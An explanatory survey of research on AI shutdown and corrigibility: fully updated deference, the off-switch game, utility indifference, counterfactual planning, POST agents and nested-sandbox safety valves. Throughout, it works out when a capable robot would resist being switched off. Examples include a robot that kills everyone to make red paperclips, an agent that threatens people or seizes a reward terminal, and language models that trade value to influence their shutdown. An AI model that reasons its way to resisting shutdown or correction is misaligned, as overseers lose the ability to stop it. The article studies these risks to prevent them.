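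Neither side disputes that the robot's uncertainty can run out. In Russell's three principles, the machine is only "initially uncertain" about human preferences. Garber and colleagues, who cite the Arbital article, proved that, in a single round, an assistant who knows everything the human knows never needs to defer. The two sides disagree about how soon the robot's reason to defer disappears and whether people should mind when it does.

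### Why an uncertain robot would accept shutdown

Arbital's example starts with a robot that has reason to defer. The robot gives each of three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, a one-third probability of being the correct one. No single outcome is close to the best for all three. The robot also believes that people's own goals roughly match the correct function, so that if U₂ is correct, people left to themselves will bring about some outcome v₂ that is fairly good under U₂, and likewise for U₁ and U₃.

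The robot comes to favour U₁ and starts working towards it. Then it sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button. It concludes that U₁ must be wrong and divides its belief equally between U₂ and U₃. It has five options:

1. Carry on with U₁.
2. Switch to U₂.
3. Switch to U₃.
4. Pursue the average of U₂ and U₃.
5. Shut down and let people pursue their own goals.

Let m be the outcome the robot would reach by pursuing the average. Shutting down is the best of the five whenever

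½U₂(m) + ½U₃(m) < ½U₂(v₂) + ½U₃(v₃).

This condition is fairly easy to meet, because people only have to do better than a compromise the robot makes without knowing which function is correct. They can be much less capable than the robot, and their goals can differ somewhat from the correct function. The condition can still fail if there are very few candidate functions. Suppose U₂ counts paperclips and U₃ counts staples. A universe filled half with each gets half of the maximum under either function, and people would never make that many paperclips or staples.

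The condition is easier to meet when there are more candidate functions. If each of ten functions values a different product, an even split achieves only a tenth of the maximum, and with a million functions it achieves a millionth. Alexander similarly argued that people could want so many different things that a very slight correlation between their goals and the robot's would be enough to make shutdown its best choice.

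### Stay on, learn, then act

The list omits the robot's option to avoid being shut down, gather more evidence about which function is correct, and then pursue that function. The robot would then no longer have to compromise, so people would lose the advantage that made shutdown attractive.

Suppose ten candidate functions are still equally likely when the programmers reach for the button. The scores in the table are invented. A score of 1 is the best conceivable result under the correct function, and pursuing a wrong function scores 0.

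| Option | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Pick one candidate now and pursue it | 0.095 |
| Pursue a compromise among all ten | 0.4 |
| Shut down and leave people in control | 0.7 |
| Stay on, learn the correct function, then pursue it | 0.95 |

If the robot can only act on what it knows now, it shuts down, since shutting down is worth 0.7 and staying on is worth 0.4. If it expects to learn the correct function with probability q, and to pursue a wrong one otherwise, staying on is worth 0.95q, which is more than 0.7 when q is above about 0.74.

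That figure falls as the robot becomes more capable relative to people. If people in control could achieve only a tenth of what is possible, the robot would stay on for any q above about 0.11.

The figure of 0.74 also assumes that the robot can't tell when its learning has failed. If it can, it has the option of shutting down later and leaving people to achieve their 0.7. Staying on is then worth

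0.95q + 0.7(1 − q) = 0.7 + 0.25q,

which is better than shutting down now for any q above 0. If resisting the programmers costs 0.05 either way, the robot needs a q above 0.2. This is the value of information again. In the one-round game it gave the robot a reason to wait for Harriet's decision, but a robot with time to investigate can use the same reasoning to put off obeying her.

### Does learning require evading shutdown?

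Russell told Alexander that the off-switch game already covers a robot that wants to keep learning. The robot's proposed action is "do nothing and keep observing", and it can announce that action and let the human decide, as it would with any other. If observing is sure to be harmless, Russell saw no problem with the robot carrying on. If observing might do harm, perhaps because the robot is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, the robot can't be certain that the human will allow it, so it has the usual reason to wait for her answer.

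A refusal could be informative too. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that it would learn correctly, and that people who can see how the learning is going would stop it 5% of the time if it were going well and 95% of the time if it were going badly. After they reach for the switch, the robot's confidence drops to

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.32.

Staying on is now worth about 0.3, so it shuts down.

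But this robot has to believe that people can recognise a failure it would not discover itself. According to Arbital, that belief is hard to build in. When the robot sees people approach the button, it can treat this as more evidence, revise its beliefs and then expect the revised beliefs to be a good guide. Decision systems generally expect this because they judge each plan by their current beliefs. Such a robot would put q close to 1 both before and after the refusal.

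The score of 0.7 for shutting down may also be too low. After switching the robot off, people would probably have other AI systems to help them, perhaps including a repaired version of the same robot. If that help raised their score to 0.9, the robot would resist only if q were above about 0.95, and if it raised their score to 0.95 or more, the robot would gain nothing by resisting. However, the robot would have to trust its replacement. If it expected people to give the replacement a goal that the robot considered wrong, it would not expect a score of 0.9.

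The robot may also finish learning before anyone tries to stop it, so letting it learn postpones the conflict without removing it. It could spend years asking questions, reading and watching people with everyone's approval. It would then resist shutdown in order to act on what it had learned, and by that point it would learn nothing new from someone pressing the off switch.

### Resisting before the learning is finished

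Uncertainty might keep a robot deferential while it is still learning, but not, according to Arbital, if the robot can foresee its own progress. A robot that expects to do better later by staying on has a reason to avoid being shut down now.

This is consistent with the Bayesian rule that an agent can't predict the direction in which its beliefs will move. A robot with ten equally likely candidates expects, on average, to give each one the same 10% probability later that it gives it today. But it can also predict that it will eventually be nearly certain of one of them, and that acting on this knowledge will be worth about 0.95. It therefore has a reason to be running when that happens, even though it doesn't know which candidate it will come to believe.

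Arbital's stronger conclusion is that if people can predict that the robot will want to run things without interference once it has seen all the evidence, a robot at least as good at prediction can too, and it will behave as if it had already reached that view. It would then be exactly as hard to correct as a robot that had the final utility function from the start.

That seems right about the off switch but too strong about the rest of the robot's behavior. A robot with a fixed goal can start pursuing it immediately, while one that is still learning has reasons to ask questions and to avoid anything it can't undo. Russell emphasized this caution in his exchange with Alexander. It gives people time, during which the robot may reveal what it has misunderstood, even if it would not then let them switch it off.

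Delay also weakens the robot's incentive to resist shutdown. Suppose people would achieve their 0.7 immediately, the robot is sure to learn correctly, and results count for 1% less with each day of waiting. If learning takes n days, staying on is worth 0.95 × 0.99ⁿ. This is about 0.703 for 30 days and 0.696 for 31, so the robot resists only if it can finish learning within 30 days. A robot that plans by its present beliefs, without considering that they will improve, accepts shutdown until its learning is complete. Uncertainty could therefore be useful for a long time in systems that are limited or learn slowly. The objection concerns systems that learn quickly and plan far ahead.

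### Preferences that the robot cannot learn

If deference ends when the robot finishes learning, designers might try to prevent it from ever finishing. They could give it a set of candidate functions and the belief that no observation will ever settle which is correct. According to Arbital, three ways of doing this each remove a condition that deference depends on.

- **People act differently depending on which function is correct.** The robot needs to believe this, because otherwise it would have no reason to think that leaving them in control would serve the correct function. But if their behaviour depends on the answer, the robot can find the answer by watching them.
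- **People act the same way whichever function is correct.** Watching them then reveals nothing. But if they can still achieve 0.7 under every candidate, a single course of action must be worth 0.7 under all of them. The robot could take that course itself, and would probably find a better one. Its compromise would be worth at least 0.7, not 0.4, so it would no longer gain by shutting down.
- **The correct function has nothing to do with human behaviour.** The robot can't learn about it from people, but it has no reason to defer to them either. Once it decides that no further evidence is available, it treats the average of the remaining candidates as a fixed goal.

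The argument about watching people has a gap, because some preferences may not exist in any observable form until people have lived with the alternatives or argued about them for a long time. To learn those preferences, a robot would have to leave people free to form them, which is better than overruling them. But it could let them deliberate and watch the result without ever letting them switch it off.

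Arbital also describes the doubt a robot would need in order to keep deferring. The robot would have to believe that its conclusion about the correct function will be wrong even after it has considered all the evidence, including that people think the conclusion is wrong. It would also have to believe that people will do better without it, and that their attempt to shut it down is a sign of this. A robot with these beliefs would trust no option except shutting down.

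Arbital compares a robot that distrusts any conclusion it reaches to a puzzle in decision theory called Death in Damascus. You can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Only one city is deadly, but Death, an excellent predictor, has told you that you will choose it. Each time you settle on one city, the prediction gives you a reason to switch to the other. Some nonstandard decision theories can represent this situation, so Arbital suggests, as a direction for research, that they might also be able to represent such a robot. It does not describe a working design.

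### What the robot ends up wanting

So far the robot has been right to expect a better result from staying on. If its final utility function is what people really want, its refusal to shut down gains them 0.25. Arbital accepts that if designers knew how to write a starting set of beliefs that would reliably lead a robot to human values, they could build that robot and let it improve itself at any speed. Alexander calls such a system a *sovereign*, meaning an AI so good that nobody would ever want to stop it, so its lack of corrigibility would not matter.

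Arbital uses T for the utility function that the robot reaches after all its learning, and V for the one that people intended. A difference between T and V is a problem because the robot's own calculation looks the same whether or not they match.

| | Robot's estimate of staying on | Result for people if it stays on | Result for people if it shuts down |
|---|---|---|---|
| T matches V | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.7 |
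| T is badly wrong | 0.95 | 0 | 0.7 |

Suppose the designers think there is an even chance that T will be badly wrong. A robot that never lets them intervene is worth 0.475 to them on average, which is less than the 0.7 they could get without it. A robot that they could stop whenever they found T to be wrong would be worth

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.825.

The switch is worth an extra 0.35 to the designers but nothing to the robot, because the robot is sure that it has learned correctly. Its value to the designers depends on the probability that they gave the robot the right way of learning, and the robot can't be relied on to share their doubts about that.

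Alexander illustrates this with a robot that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, which it guesses is blue. People try to shut it down, arguing that if they stay in control, whatever they make will at least be the right colour. The robot asks what the colour is, learns that it is red, kills everyone and makes red paperclips. It was uncertain about something people cared about and resolved that uncertainty correctly, but it never doubted that it should make paperclips.

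The forum post *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* separates the facts a robot learns from the rule it uses to turn those facts into a goal. Any capable robot will learn the facts, even a hostile one, since knowing what people want helps it deceive them. The rule is harder to get right, since an alien civilisation would use the same Bayesian updating but write a different rule for deciding what is worth pursuing, given a description of the world. The designers might have to define "human" in advance, for example, so that the robot could find the people whose preferences it is supposed to serve. If they get the definition wrong, more evidence will not correct it.

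As Soares and colleagues had warned, a robot would also resist changes to this rule. That would make it hard for designers to keep improving the rule as AI systems become more capable. They could put a better rule into each new system, but the older systems would have to let themselves be replaced. One precaution is to do the learning in a program that takes no actions, and to inspect what it has learned before giving the result to a robot. This helps only as far as people can understand what the program has learned.

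### Can a broad enough prior solve the problem?

A defender of objective uncertainty can say that Alexander's robot had a bad prior. Anyone who uses this approach would insist on giving some probability to the utility function people really have. If the true function is among the candidates and the robot learns well, it will be right about whether shutdown is a mistake. Errors of this kind should therefore become rarer as AI improves. On this view, fully updated deference only combines the known problem of a misspecified prior with the practical difficulty of building systems that keep their beliefs accurate.

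Russell's answer to Yudkowsky was similar. The robot starts from a weak prior and narrows it gradually, asking permission or observing more whenever it still has something useful to learn. He told Alexander that absolute certainty about something false "should never happen". To end up certain that people want coloured paperclips, the robot would need a prior that assigned zero probability to every other possibility.

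Yudkowsky replied that certainty isn't required. The robot stops investigating when it expects to lose more than it gains by gathering further evidence, and then acts on the average of the remaining candidates. He expected that average to be far from human values for any rule people currently know how to write. Including the true function in the prior may therefore not be enough if the robot stops investigating while that function still has little weight.

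The robot's assumptions about how preferences lead to behaviour also matter. Someone who always picks the best option for one utility function makes the same choices as someone who always picks the worst option for its opposite. If the robot initially treats the first explanation as nine times as likely as the second, a million observations of the person's choices won't change that ratio. Only assumptions about human error can separate the two. The robot would need those assumptions even if its prior covered every utility function that a computer program could express, and so included the right one if there is one.

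There may be no right utility function for the robot to learn. *The Specification Trap* (2025) takes up the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some human values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can rank them. In an assistance game, the robot can be uncertain about which utility function a person has, but it assumes that she has one. Suppose someone chooses her family over her career on six occasions out of ten, and does not think that either matters more. The robot will look for weights and an error rate that explain those choices, and with enough data it may become confident about a trade-off that she has never made. Alexander had a more everyday version of this worry. People want different things at different times, want things without wanting their consequences, and are sometimes wrong about what they want, so somebody has to decide in advance how the robot should interpret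 their wants.

Russell thought that this objection understated the progress. He wrote that if someone asks for the square root of a trillion-digit number, an algorithm that provably finds it is a real answer, even though it isn't the square root itself. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human values is probably much simpler than a full description of them, and that finding such a rule would bring people closer to a safe sovereign. But he denied that it would bring them any closer to a robot they could switch off.

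### How much does a small error matter?

Russell also argued that the robot's final goal doesn't have to be perfect. If its prior excludes the true function but includes one so close that pursuing it would give people 99.9% of the value they could have had, they would still be much better off than if they had relied on their own efforts. Alexander had written that a robot whose goal was only 0.1% wrong would also refuse to shut down. Both claims can be true, because a robot can be impossible to stop and still do very little harm.

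Russell defined the size of an error by its effect on people, so his conclusion follows from that definition. A small mistake in the formula can still have a large effect, as in Carey's example of a robot with one wrong sign, and Yudkowsky was thinking of errors like that.

Arbital lists some cases in which a robot may not come into conflict with people even though its goal differs from theirs. The same outcome may be best by both goals, or the robot may have a limited task that leaves people free to arrange the rest of the world. The robot may expect its preferred outcome to satisfy people well enough that they won't try to stop it. Or it may lose more by fighting than it would gain. If the outcome with people in control is worth 0.93 by the robot's standard, and fighting would leave it with 0.90 after a loss of 0.05 from the fight itself, the robot shuts down.

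That last case depends on people being nearly as capable as the robot. In the main example, the gap between 0.7 and 0.95 comes entirely from a difference in ability, so it would exist even if the robot and people had identical goals. A much more capable robot would have a strong incentive to resist, no matter how little its goals differed from people's.

### Is it reasonable to ask for more?

Some critics think the objection asks for something irrational. In their view, a robot that knows a person is the worse judge, yet always lets her overrule it, throws away value that she herself would have wanted. Milli and colleagues had already shown that the best robot becomes less obedient as it learns what a fallible person prefers. On this view, the robot only needs to take every correction seriously as evidence, and people will keep their influence unless they repeatedly give orders without good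 reason.

No real robot will be completely updated, either. Suppose a robot thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that it has misunderstood what people want, and that each independent objection is 20 times as likely if it has misunderstood. After six objections, it is still about 94% sure that it is right. After seven, it is about 44% sure, and by the earlier figures it shuts down. A good reasoner might also suspect that its list of possible explanations leaves out the right one, and start looking for others.

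But the objections have to be independent, which they are not if everyone is reacting to the same news report. The robot must also believe that people are more likely to object if it is wrong. If its model predicts that confused people will protest whether it is right or wrong, a thousand objections will not change its confidence. This kind of deference works well for correcting incomplete or unlucky learning. It fails if the fault is in how the robot interprets corrections, as it was in Carey's game.

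Alexander thought that Russell and Yudkowsky differed mainly over whether a robot could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody could correct. That also explains why they wanted different things from an off switch. If the only danger is that the robot hasn't finished learning, its deference can reasonably fade as it learns. But designers who may have given it the wrong prior or learning rule need a switch that still works once the robot has finished learning and is confident of the result. Such mistakes are likely if, as Neth argued, a correct prior is about as hard to specify as the preferences themselves. The objection therefore succeeds if the switch is meant to correct these mistakes, at least against capable robots that rely on uncertainty alone.

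### Deference that learning does not use up

Utility indifference doesn't depend on the robot being uncertain. The compensation rises with the utility the robot expects from staying on, so learning doesn't change its indifference to being switched off. The robot also remains just as willing to let the switch stop working.

A robot might also defer because people value control for its own sake. In the main example, it would accept shutdown if losing control harmed people by more than 0.25, the difference between 0.95 and 0.7. This reason to defer would remain however much the robot learned, provided it had correctly learned how much people cared about control. A robot with the wrong prior might get that wrong too.

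*Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"*, a review of Russell's 2019 book by someone who had worked at his centre for two summers, found that the book only partly answered the objection. Russell wanted to ensure that the robot's candidate preferences included the true ones, and to let the robot add features that its designers had not thought of. Even if all that worked, the reviewer wrote, the robot could still work out everything about how a person behaves, update its beliefs and stop accepting corrections. This might be fine if designers were very confident that human behaviour reveals human preferences. The reviewer's main worry was that the approach needs each of several components to be nearly right.

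The review describes *approval-directed* agents as an alternative. An agent, Arthur, estimates how highly a person, Hugh, would rate each possible action if Hugh thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest rating. Arthur doesn't choose actions for their later results. If Hugh would give a low rating to disabling the off switch, Arthur leaves it alone, and knowing Hugh perfectly would only make Arthur surer of that rating. The reviewer expected errors in Arthur's predictions to make him less useful but almost never to turn him against Hugh.

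Commenters on the review were less sure, because Arthur has to learn what it means for Hugh to think about something at length, and that may be as hard to specify as Hugh's preferences. Arthur might also hide an unwelcome discovery from Hugh if Hugh would approve of that more than of being told.

Designers could also train a system to defer without giving it a theory of why it should. According to *The Veto Variable*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano has suggested that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown during training could plausibly make corrigibility stable. The system's willingness to stop would then come from its training, so it would not have to disappear as the system learned more about what people want.

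## Which approach later researchers took up

Researchers have used the Berkeley group's off-switch game more often than Orseau and Armstrong's interruption scheme, although recent papers on shutdown regularly cite both. At least six later works, including those by Wängberg, Garber, Benavoli and their colleagues, changed the game to see whether the robot would still wait for the human's decision. At least three built on the interruption scheme or generalised it. Later researchers have mainly used utility indifference in altered forms, and some of the newest proposals rely on neither indifference nor uncertainty about objectives.

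### Background citations and working methods

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models stop when told to. It cites both 2016 papers in a list of nine works proposing ways to remove or counteract an agent's incentive to avoid shutdown, but its test uses neither theory. To explain why a model might resist, it cites an older line of argument that includes work by Omohundro, Soares and colleagues, and Russell's book *Human Compatible*. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), another test of language models, also cites Russell's book.

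Some papers cite the 2016 work to contrast it with their own. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to convert any goal into one that leads an agent to accept updates. It objects that the off-switch result applies only to an agent already trying to maximise a human's utility, and that nobody yet knows how to build such an agent. It also distinguishes its aim of a corrigible reward function from Orseau and Armstrong's aim of a corrigible policy.

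*The Oversight Game* (2025) is closer to the Berkeley work, but it is about when to use a limited supply of human oversight, not how to learn what the human wants.

### Assistance games after 2017

Russell's 2019 book brought the uncertainty account to general readers. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Rohin Shah and colleagues argued that a robot should learn and act in a single process. It can then ask a question when the answer starts to matter, and put off a decision until it has that answer.

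Such games are hard to solve, because the robot has to plan for everything it might come to believe. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) identified a class of games in which one human action is enough to reveal the goal. Solving these games takes about as much computing as planning with a known goal.

In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and have one block each left to place, with the person going first. She wants either a "wide" shape, with both remaining blocks at the side, or a "tall" shape, with one at the side and one on top, placed in either order.

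Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that she acts as though she were working alone. If she wants the wide shape, she has to put her block at the side. If she wants the tall one, either place will do, so the robot expects each half the time. When the robot's prior probability for "wide" is b, seeing a block at the side raises it to

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b).

If b is 0.2, the result is only 1/3. The robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it puts its own block on top and builds the wrong thing. She can't fix this by starting on top, because the robot would then be sure she wanted the tall shape. Whenever b is below 1/3, nothing she does will get her the wide shape. Assuming she is more rational doesn't help, since a perfectly rational person working alone would be just as ambiguous. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an *inference ceiling*.

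Their own robot assumes that she chooses her move partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the tall shape would put her block on top, where nobody could misread it, so a block at the side must mean "wide". The robot then builds the wide shape for any b above 0, however small. Signalling this way doesn't hinder her, since both orders complete the tall shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that one round of this reasoning gives the best joint strategy whenever every goal has its own signal and signalling never hinders the task.

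This removes one way a robot can be impossible to steer, but only among goals already on its list. The game has no off switch, and "corrigible" here means that the person can get the robot to pursue any of those goals. The robot can also read too much into an action. If the person wants the tall shape but puts her block at the side without thinking about the robot, which is an equally good first move, she will get the wide shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that earlier researchers had worried about this sensitivity. They reply that their robot at least responds more to what people do, which gives people more control over the result.

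### Planning in a world where the switch does nothing

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) applies the idea behind indifference to the agent's model of the world instead of its reward. The agent learns from the real world but plans in a deliberately altered copy, the *planning world*, then carries out the chosen action in the real world. Pressing the emergency stop button in the real world makes the agent do nothing from then on. In the planning world, someone can still press the button, but the agent keeps operating. It therefore has no direct reason to use any resources to prevent a press.

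Orseau and Armstrong's ideal agent also planned as though it would carry out all its actions. Yudkowsky had objected that a capable agent would foresee the button. Holtman's design partly addresses this objection, because the agent can know what the button looks like and who is about to press it, yet still score its plans as if the press had no effect on it.

The same technique handles changes of goal. In Holtman's example, people can use a terminal to give a paperclip-making agent a new reward function while it runs. In the next step, the agent can either make 10 paperclips or enter its own function, which gives a reward of 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. An agent that expects the terminal to determine its later rewards will enter its own function, and would even fight the people guarding the terminal for a 1% chance of success. Holtman's agent scores all future steps by the function now in the terminal, so entering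 a new one would mean 10 fewer paperclips and no extra reward.

Holtman had earlier built an agent with exactly the same behaviour by adding a balancing term to its reward, using Armstrong's indifference methods. The newer design makes it easier to see why the behaviour follows. It also makes the remaining problems easier to describe:

- **Threats.** The agent might plan to threaten people into making paperclips, and predict that threats work better once it has blocked access to the button.
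- **Scrap metal.** The agent doesn't care what signal the terminal sends, but it may still want the terminal's parts.
- **Conflict in the planning world.** The people in the agent's model have no working terminal, and in Holtman's simulations they sometimes attacked the agent. This affected how the real agent behaved.

Holtman suggested addressing the threats with close supervision and an automatic stop if the agent's expected score rises above a set limit. Designers could address the scrap metal problem by putting the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent a cheaper supply nearby. The conflict is a version of the 2016 worry about how people would respond to a failed button. Holtman did not claim to eliminate the risk and recommended several independent safety mechanisms.

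### One test for both approaches

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt compared the two lines of work using a single definition. They call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

1. **Obedience.** It shuts down whenever the human tells it to, along with any other agents it has created.
2. **Vigilance.** It makes sure that she asks for shutdown whenever, given what she knows, letting it continue would be worse than stopping it.
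3. **Caution.** Shutting it down leaves her no worse off, on average, than a neutral starting point. Otherwise the agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

They proved that such an agent never harms her on average. The definition still allows some manipulation. For example, an agent could cure cancer while talking her into giving it more computing power, if the overall result was good for her.

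Utility indifference produces only a weaker form of this property, and only under strong assumptions. One assumption is that the agent will still be able to shut down, whatever it did earlier. This assumption fails for the construction agent that left the safe halt out of its software.

A variant from 2016 called *causal indifference* does better. The agent imagines the shutdown instruction arriving and then not arriving, and adds its scores in the two cases. It ignores any influence it has over which case happens. With the figures used earlier, the construction agent scores 10 − 1,000 = −990 without the halt and 9.9 + 0 = 9.9 with it, so it chooses to include it. Like Armstrong's unreliable wire, the method also removes the agent's reason to build an arm that presses the button after a bad coin toss.

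A causally indifferent agent still has no reason to tell the human what she needs to know. It neither encourages nor prevents an instruction, so it can let her keep believing that everything is fine.

CIRL aims at a different property, which Carey and Everitt call *shutdown alignment*, meaning that the agent shuts down whenever it should, whether or not the human's instruction is right. Their example is a chatbot that manipulates its user's instruction and then does the opposite of what she says. It is shutdown aligned because it can work out what she wants and stop at the right times, but it would fail her if she came to care only about being obeyed.

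When an agent is uncertain, being shutdown aligned can require it to defer to the human. Carey and Everitt proved that a shutdown-aligned agent has to let the human judge, and then obey her, if it meets four conditions: it does not always shut down, it controls whether it shuts down, it is cautious, and it always allows that she may be right when she asks it to stop. This extends the lesson of the off-switch game to people whose behaviour follows no particular model of rationality. It does not help with an agent that has stopped being uncertain.

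Carey and Everitt's own algorithm maximises an ordinary reward and treats their three conditions as constraints. It works whenever some policy meets all three, but the definitions of vigilance and caution include the human's true utility function. Designers who had that function could tell the agent to maximise it instead. Carey and Everitt suggested approximating the conditions, for example with AI advisers that debate a plan in front of the user, or with penalties for actions that are hard to reverse.

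### Preferences only between futures of the same length

In Elliott Thornley's proposal, the agent has *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST). A trajectory is everything the agent does and everything that follows, up to the moment it shuts down. The proposal requires neither compensation nor uncertainty about what people want, and *The Veto Variable* calls it the leading corrigibility proposal in the literature.

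Suppose an agent can collect 1 or 2 coins in a short trajectory, or 10 in a long one. It prefers 2 coins to 1 in the short trajectory, but has no preference between either of those outcomes and 10 coins in the long one.

This differs from indifference. An agent that is indifferent between two options values them equally, so improving one makes the agent prefer it. If the agent were indifferent between the long trajectory and the short one with 1 coin, it would have to prefer the short one with 2 coins to the long one. A POST agent has no preference between the long trajectory and either short one. Its preferences are *incomplete*, and no single utility function can represent them.

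To see how this protects the switch, suppose that disabling it costs the agent 1 coin and raises the chance of a long trajectory from 60% to 95%. The agent compares the results for each length separately:

| Length | Coins if it leaves the switch alone | Coins if it disables the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 1 |
| Long | 10 | 9 |

The agent leaves the switch alone because disabling it is worse at both trajectory lengths, and the agent gives no weight to the greater chance of a long trajectory. A robot with Armstrong's compensation would do the same. If disabling the switch gained a coin at each length, both would disable it, so neither has a positive reason to keep the switch working.

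However, the POST agent does not need to calculate a correction, so it avoids the incentive to distort estimates that Armstrong's method can create. The two methods also avoid Thornley's theorem differently. Utility indifference makes being switched off and staying on equally good, while POST leaves the agent with no preference between them without making them equally good.

Thornley et al., in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, trained simple agents to behave in this way in small grid worlds. Their reward function pays less for a trajectory length that the agent has already chosen often, so the agent learns to vary the length at random. They measured two things. *Neutrality* is highest when the agent is equally likely to choose each length. With two lengths it is 1 for an even split and about 0.47 for a split of 90% to 10%. *Usefulness* compares the coins the agent collects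 with the most it could have collected in the same time:

Usefulness = Σ P(length) × (coins collected at that length / most possible at that length).

An agent might choose the short trajectory half the time and the long one half the time. If it collects every coin it can in the short trajectory and half as many as it can in the long one, its Usefulness is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the training to larger neural networks and to language models. They report that agents trained this way scored 11% or 18% higher on Usefulness than conventionally trained agents, depending on the learning algorithm. They also tested two language models, Qwen and Llama, on a kind of choice absent from their training, in which the model could give something up to influence when it would be shut down.

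| Measure | Qwen before / after training | Llama before / after training |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 / 0.30 | 0.42 / 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice | 0.59 / 0.01 | 0.53 / 0.00 |

The improvement carried over to a new situation, which matters because nobody can train an agent on every way of avoiding shutdown. But a model that satisfied POST would never give something up to change the time of its shutdown, and Qwen still did so with an average probability of 0.30. At that rate, Qwen would do so at least once in ten independent choices 97% of the time.

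### What neutrality costs

In June 2026, Thorstad argued that POST makes agents worse at their tasks. In one of the grid worlds, a trajectory lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. Suppose the agent can collect 1 coin in two steps or 2 coins in five. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collects 2 coins, while a fully neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 1.5. If the longer trajectory offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would still press the button only half the time and average 50.5.

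Both agents have a Usefulness of 1, because each collects as many coins as it can in the time it has. The gains of 11% and 18% therefore don't resolve Thorstad's objection. He compares the neutral agent to someone who refuses to pay taxes because, whether or not they end up in jail, they would rather have kept the money. Such a person ignores the fact that not paying makes jail more likely. Cullen and colleagues recognised that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense, which the total number of coins measures better.

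How much performance this loses depends on how often an agent has to prolong its own operation to do its job. If a flat battery ended a trajectory, for instance, a neutral robot would have no preference for recharging. Thorstad accepts that some safety measures are worth a loss of performance. But he objects that nobody has shown that agents would resist shutdown in the cases that matter most, so developers may be giving up performance to prevent something that would not happen.

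### A shutdown request as evidence

Thorstad's doubt rests partly on the idea behind CIRL. He gives the example of asking his dog to drop something unpleasant. The dog wants to eat it, but once asked, he would rather drop it. Thornley's theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to do anything. Thorstad adds an earlier step in which people can request a shutdown, and the agent takes the request into account before deciding what to do about the button.

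Suppose an agent thinks that continuing has a 99% chance of being worth 10 and a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe worth −500. Continuing is then worth 4.9 on average, so the agent prefers it to being switched off, which is worth 0. Now suppose that people request a shutdown in 90% of cases where a catastrophe is coming and in 5% of the others. After a request, the probability of catastrophe is

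(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.15.

Continuing is now worth about −68, so the agent shuts down. People do not have to be very reliable for this to work, because so much is at stake. Thorstad adds that people could strengthen the evidence by saying how worried they are.

He also gives a reason that doesn't depend on learning anything, so it would remain after the agent had learned all it could about the consequences. Thornley's theorem assumes that an agent cares whether it has tampered with its button only because of what happens as a result. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes would see a difference between obeying a request and defying it, even if everything afterwards were the same.

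The defence is partial because it covers only requests to prevent a catastrophe, and only agents that understand and care about what people want. Carey's robot with the sign error would not qualify, since it rules out any chance that its action will do harm. Thorstad answers that anyone who expects agents to ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe must give reasons to think the agents would be that confused or that indifferent to people. Thornley argued that it would be hard to build an agent that always does what people want. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall well short of that standard and still be unwilling to cause a catastrophe after being told to stop.

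### Making shutdown the main goal

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, describes an AI whose main goal is to be switched off and whose second goal is to help people. The AI does the work it was given if it can't reach its own switch, but switches itself off if it is capable enough to be dangerous. Soares and colleagues tried to prevent an AI from causing its own shutdown, whereas Conitzer uses that behaviour as the safety mechanism.

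The design puts one *sandbox*, a closed computing environment, inside another, with the off switch between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, and the inner one is deliberately weak, so that an AI with any dangerous ability can open it and reach the switch. For example, visiting a certain public website could open the inner sandbox, so an AI that gained free access to the web could switch itself off immediately. An AI that was becoming able to manipulate its users could open it by solving puzzles about what other people are thinking.

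Conitzer cites the off-switch game and the replies to it by Carey, Milli and colleagues, and Neth, but does not cite Orseau and Armstrong. He thinks approaches in which people decide when to stop the AI require those people to judge well and act on their judgment. They may do neither, especially if the AI is still useful to them. His own scheme leaves the timing to the AI.

He sketches a proof that nobody would ever build a dangerous AI under this scheme, given four assumptions:

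1. For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to break out of the inner sandbox.
2. Developers test an AI between those two levels before they build a stronger one.
3. That AI breaks out and presses the button immediately.
4. The developers then stop building stronger systems.

Conitzer calls these assumptions strong. The fourth depends on people as much as the off-switch game does, since a company could respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and trying again. The third could fail if earlier training had taught the AI to complete every objective it receives, because it might then delay its shutdown to finish its second goal. People could also come to depend on the AI if it takes years to escape. Conitzer offers the scheme as a failsafe to combine with other methods.

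### What AI companies ask of their models

The companies' published instructions come closest to a direct commitment on shutdown. The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, prohibited them from adopting self-preservation or avoiding shutdown as goals of their own. This rule limits a model's goals, but it doesn't compensate the model for being switched off or require it to treat a shutdown as evidence about its objectives.

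The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 asks them not to undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut them down, though they may object openly. The company's reason is that imperfect training could give a model harmful values without the model or anyone else noticing. Here the developer is uncertain about the model's objective. Anthropic wants the commitment to hold even when the model is confident in its own judgment, whereas Robbie would stop deferring to Harriet in that situation.
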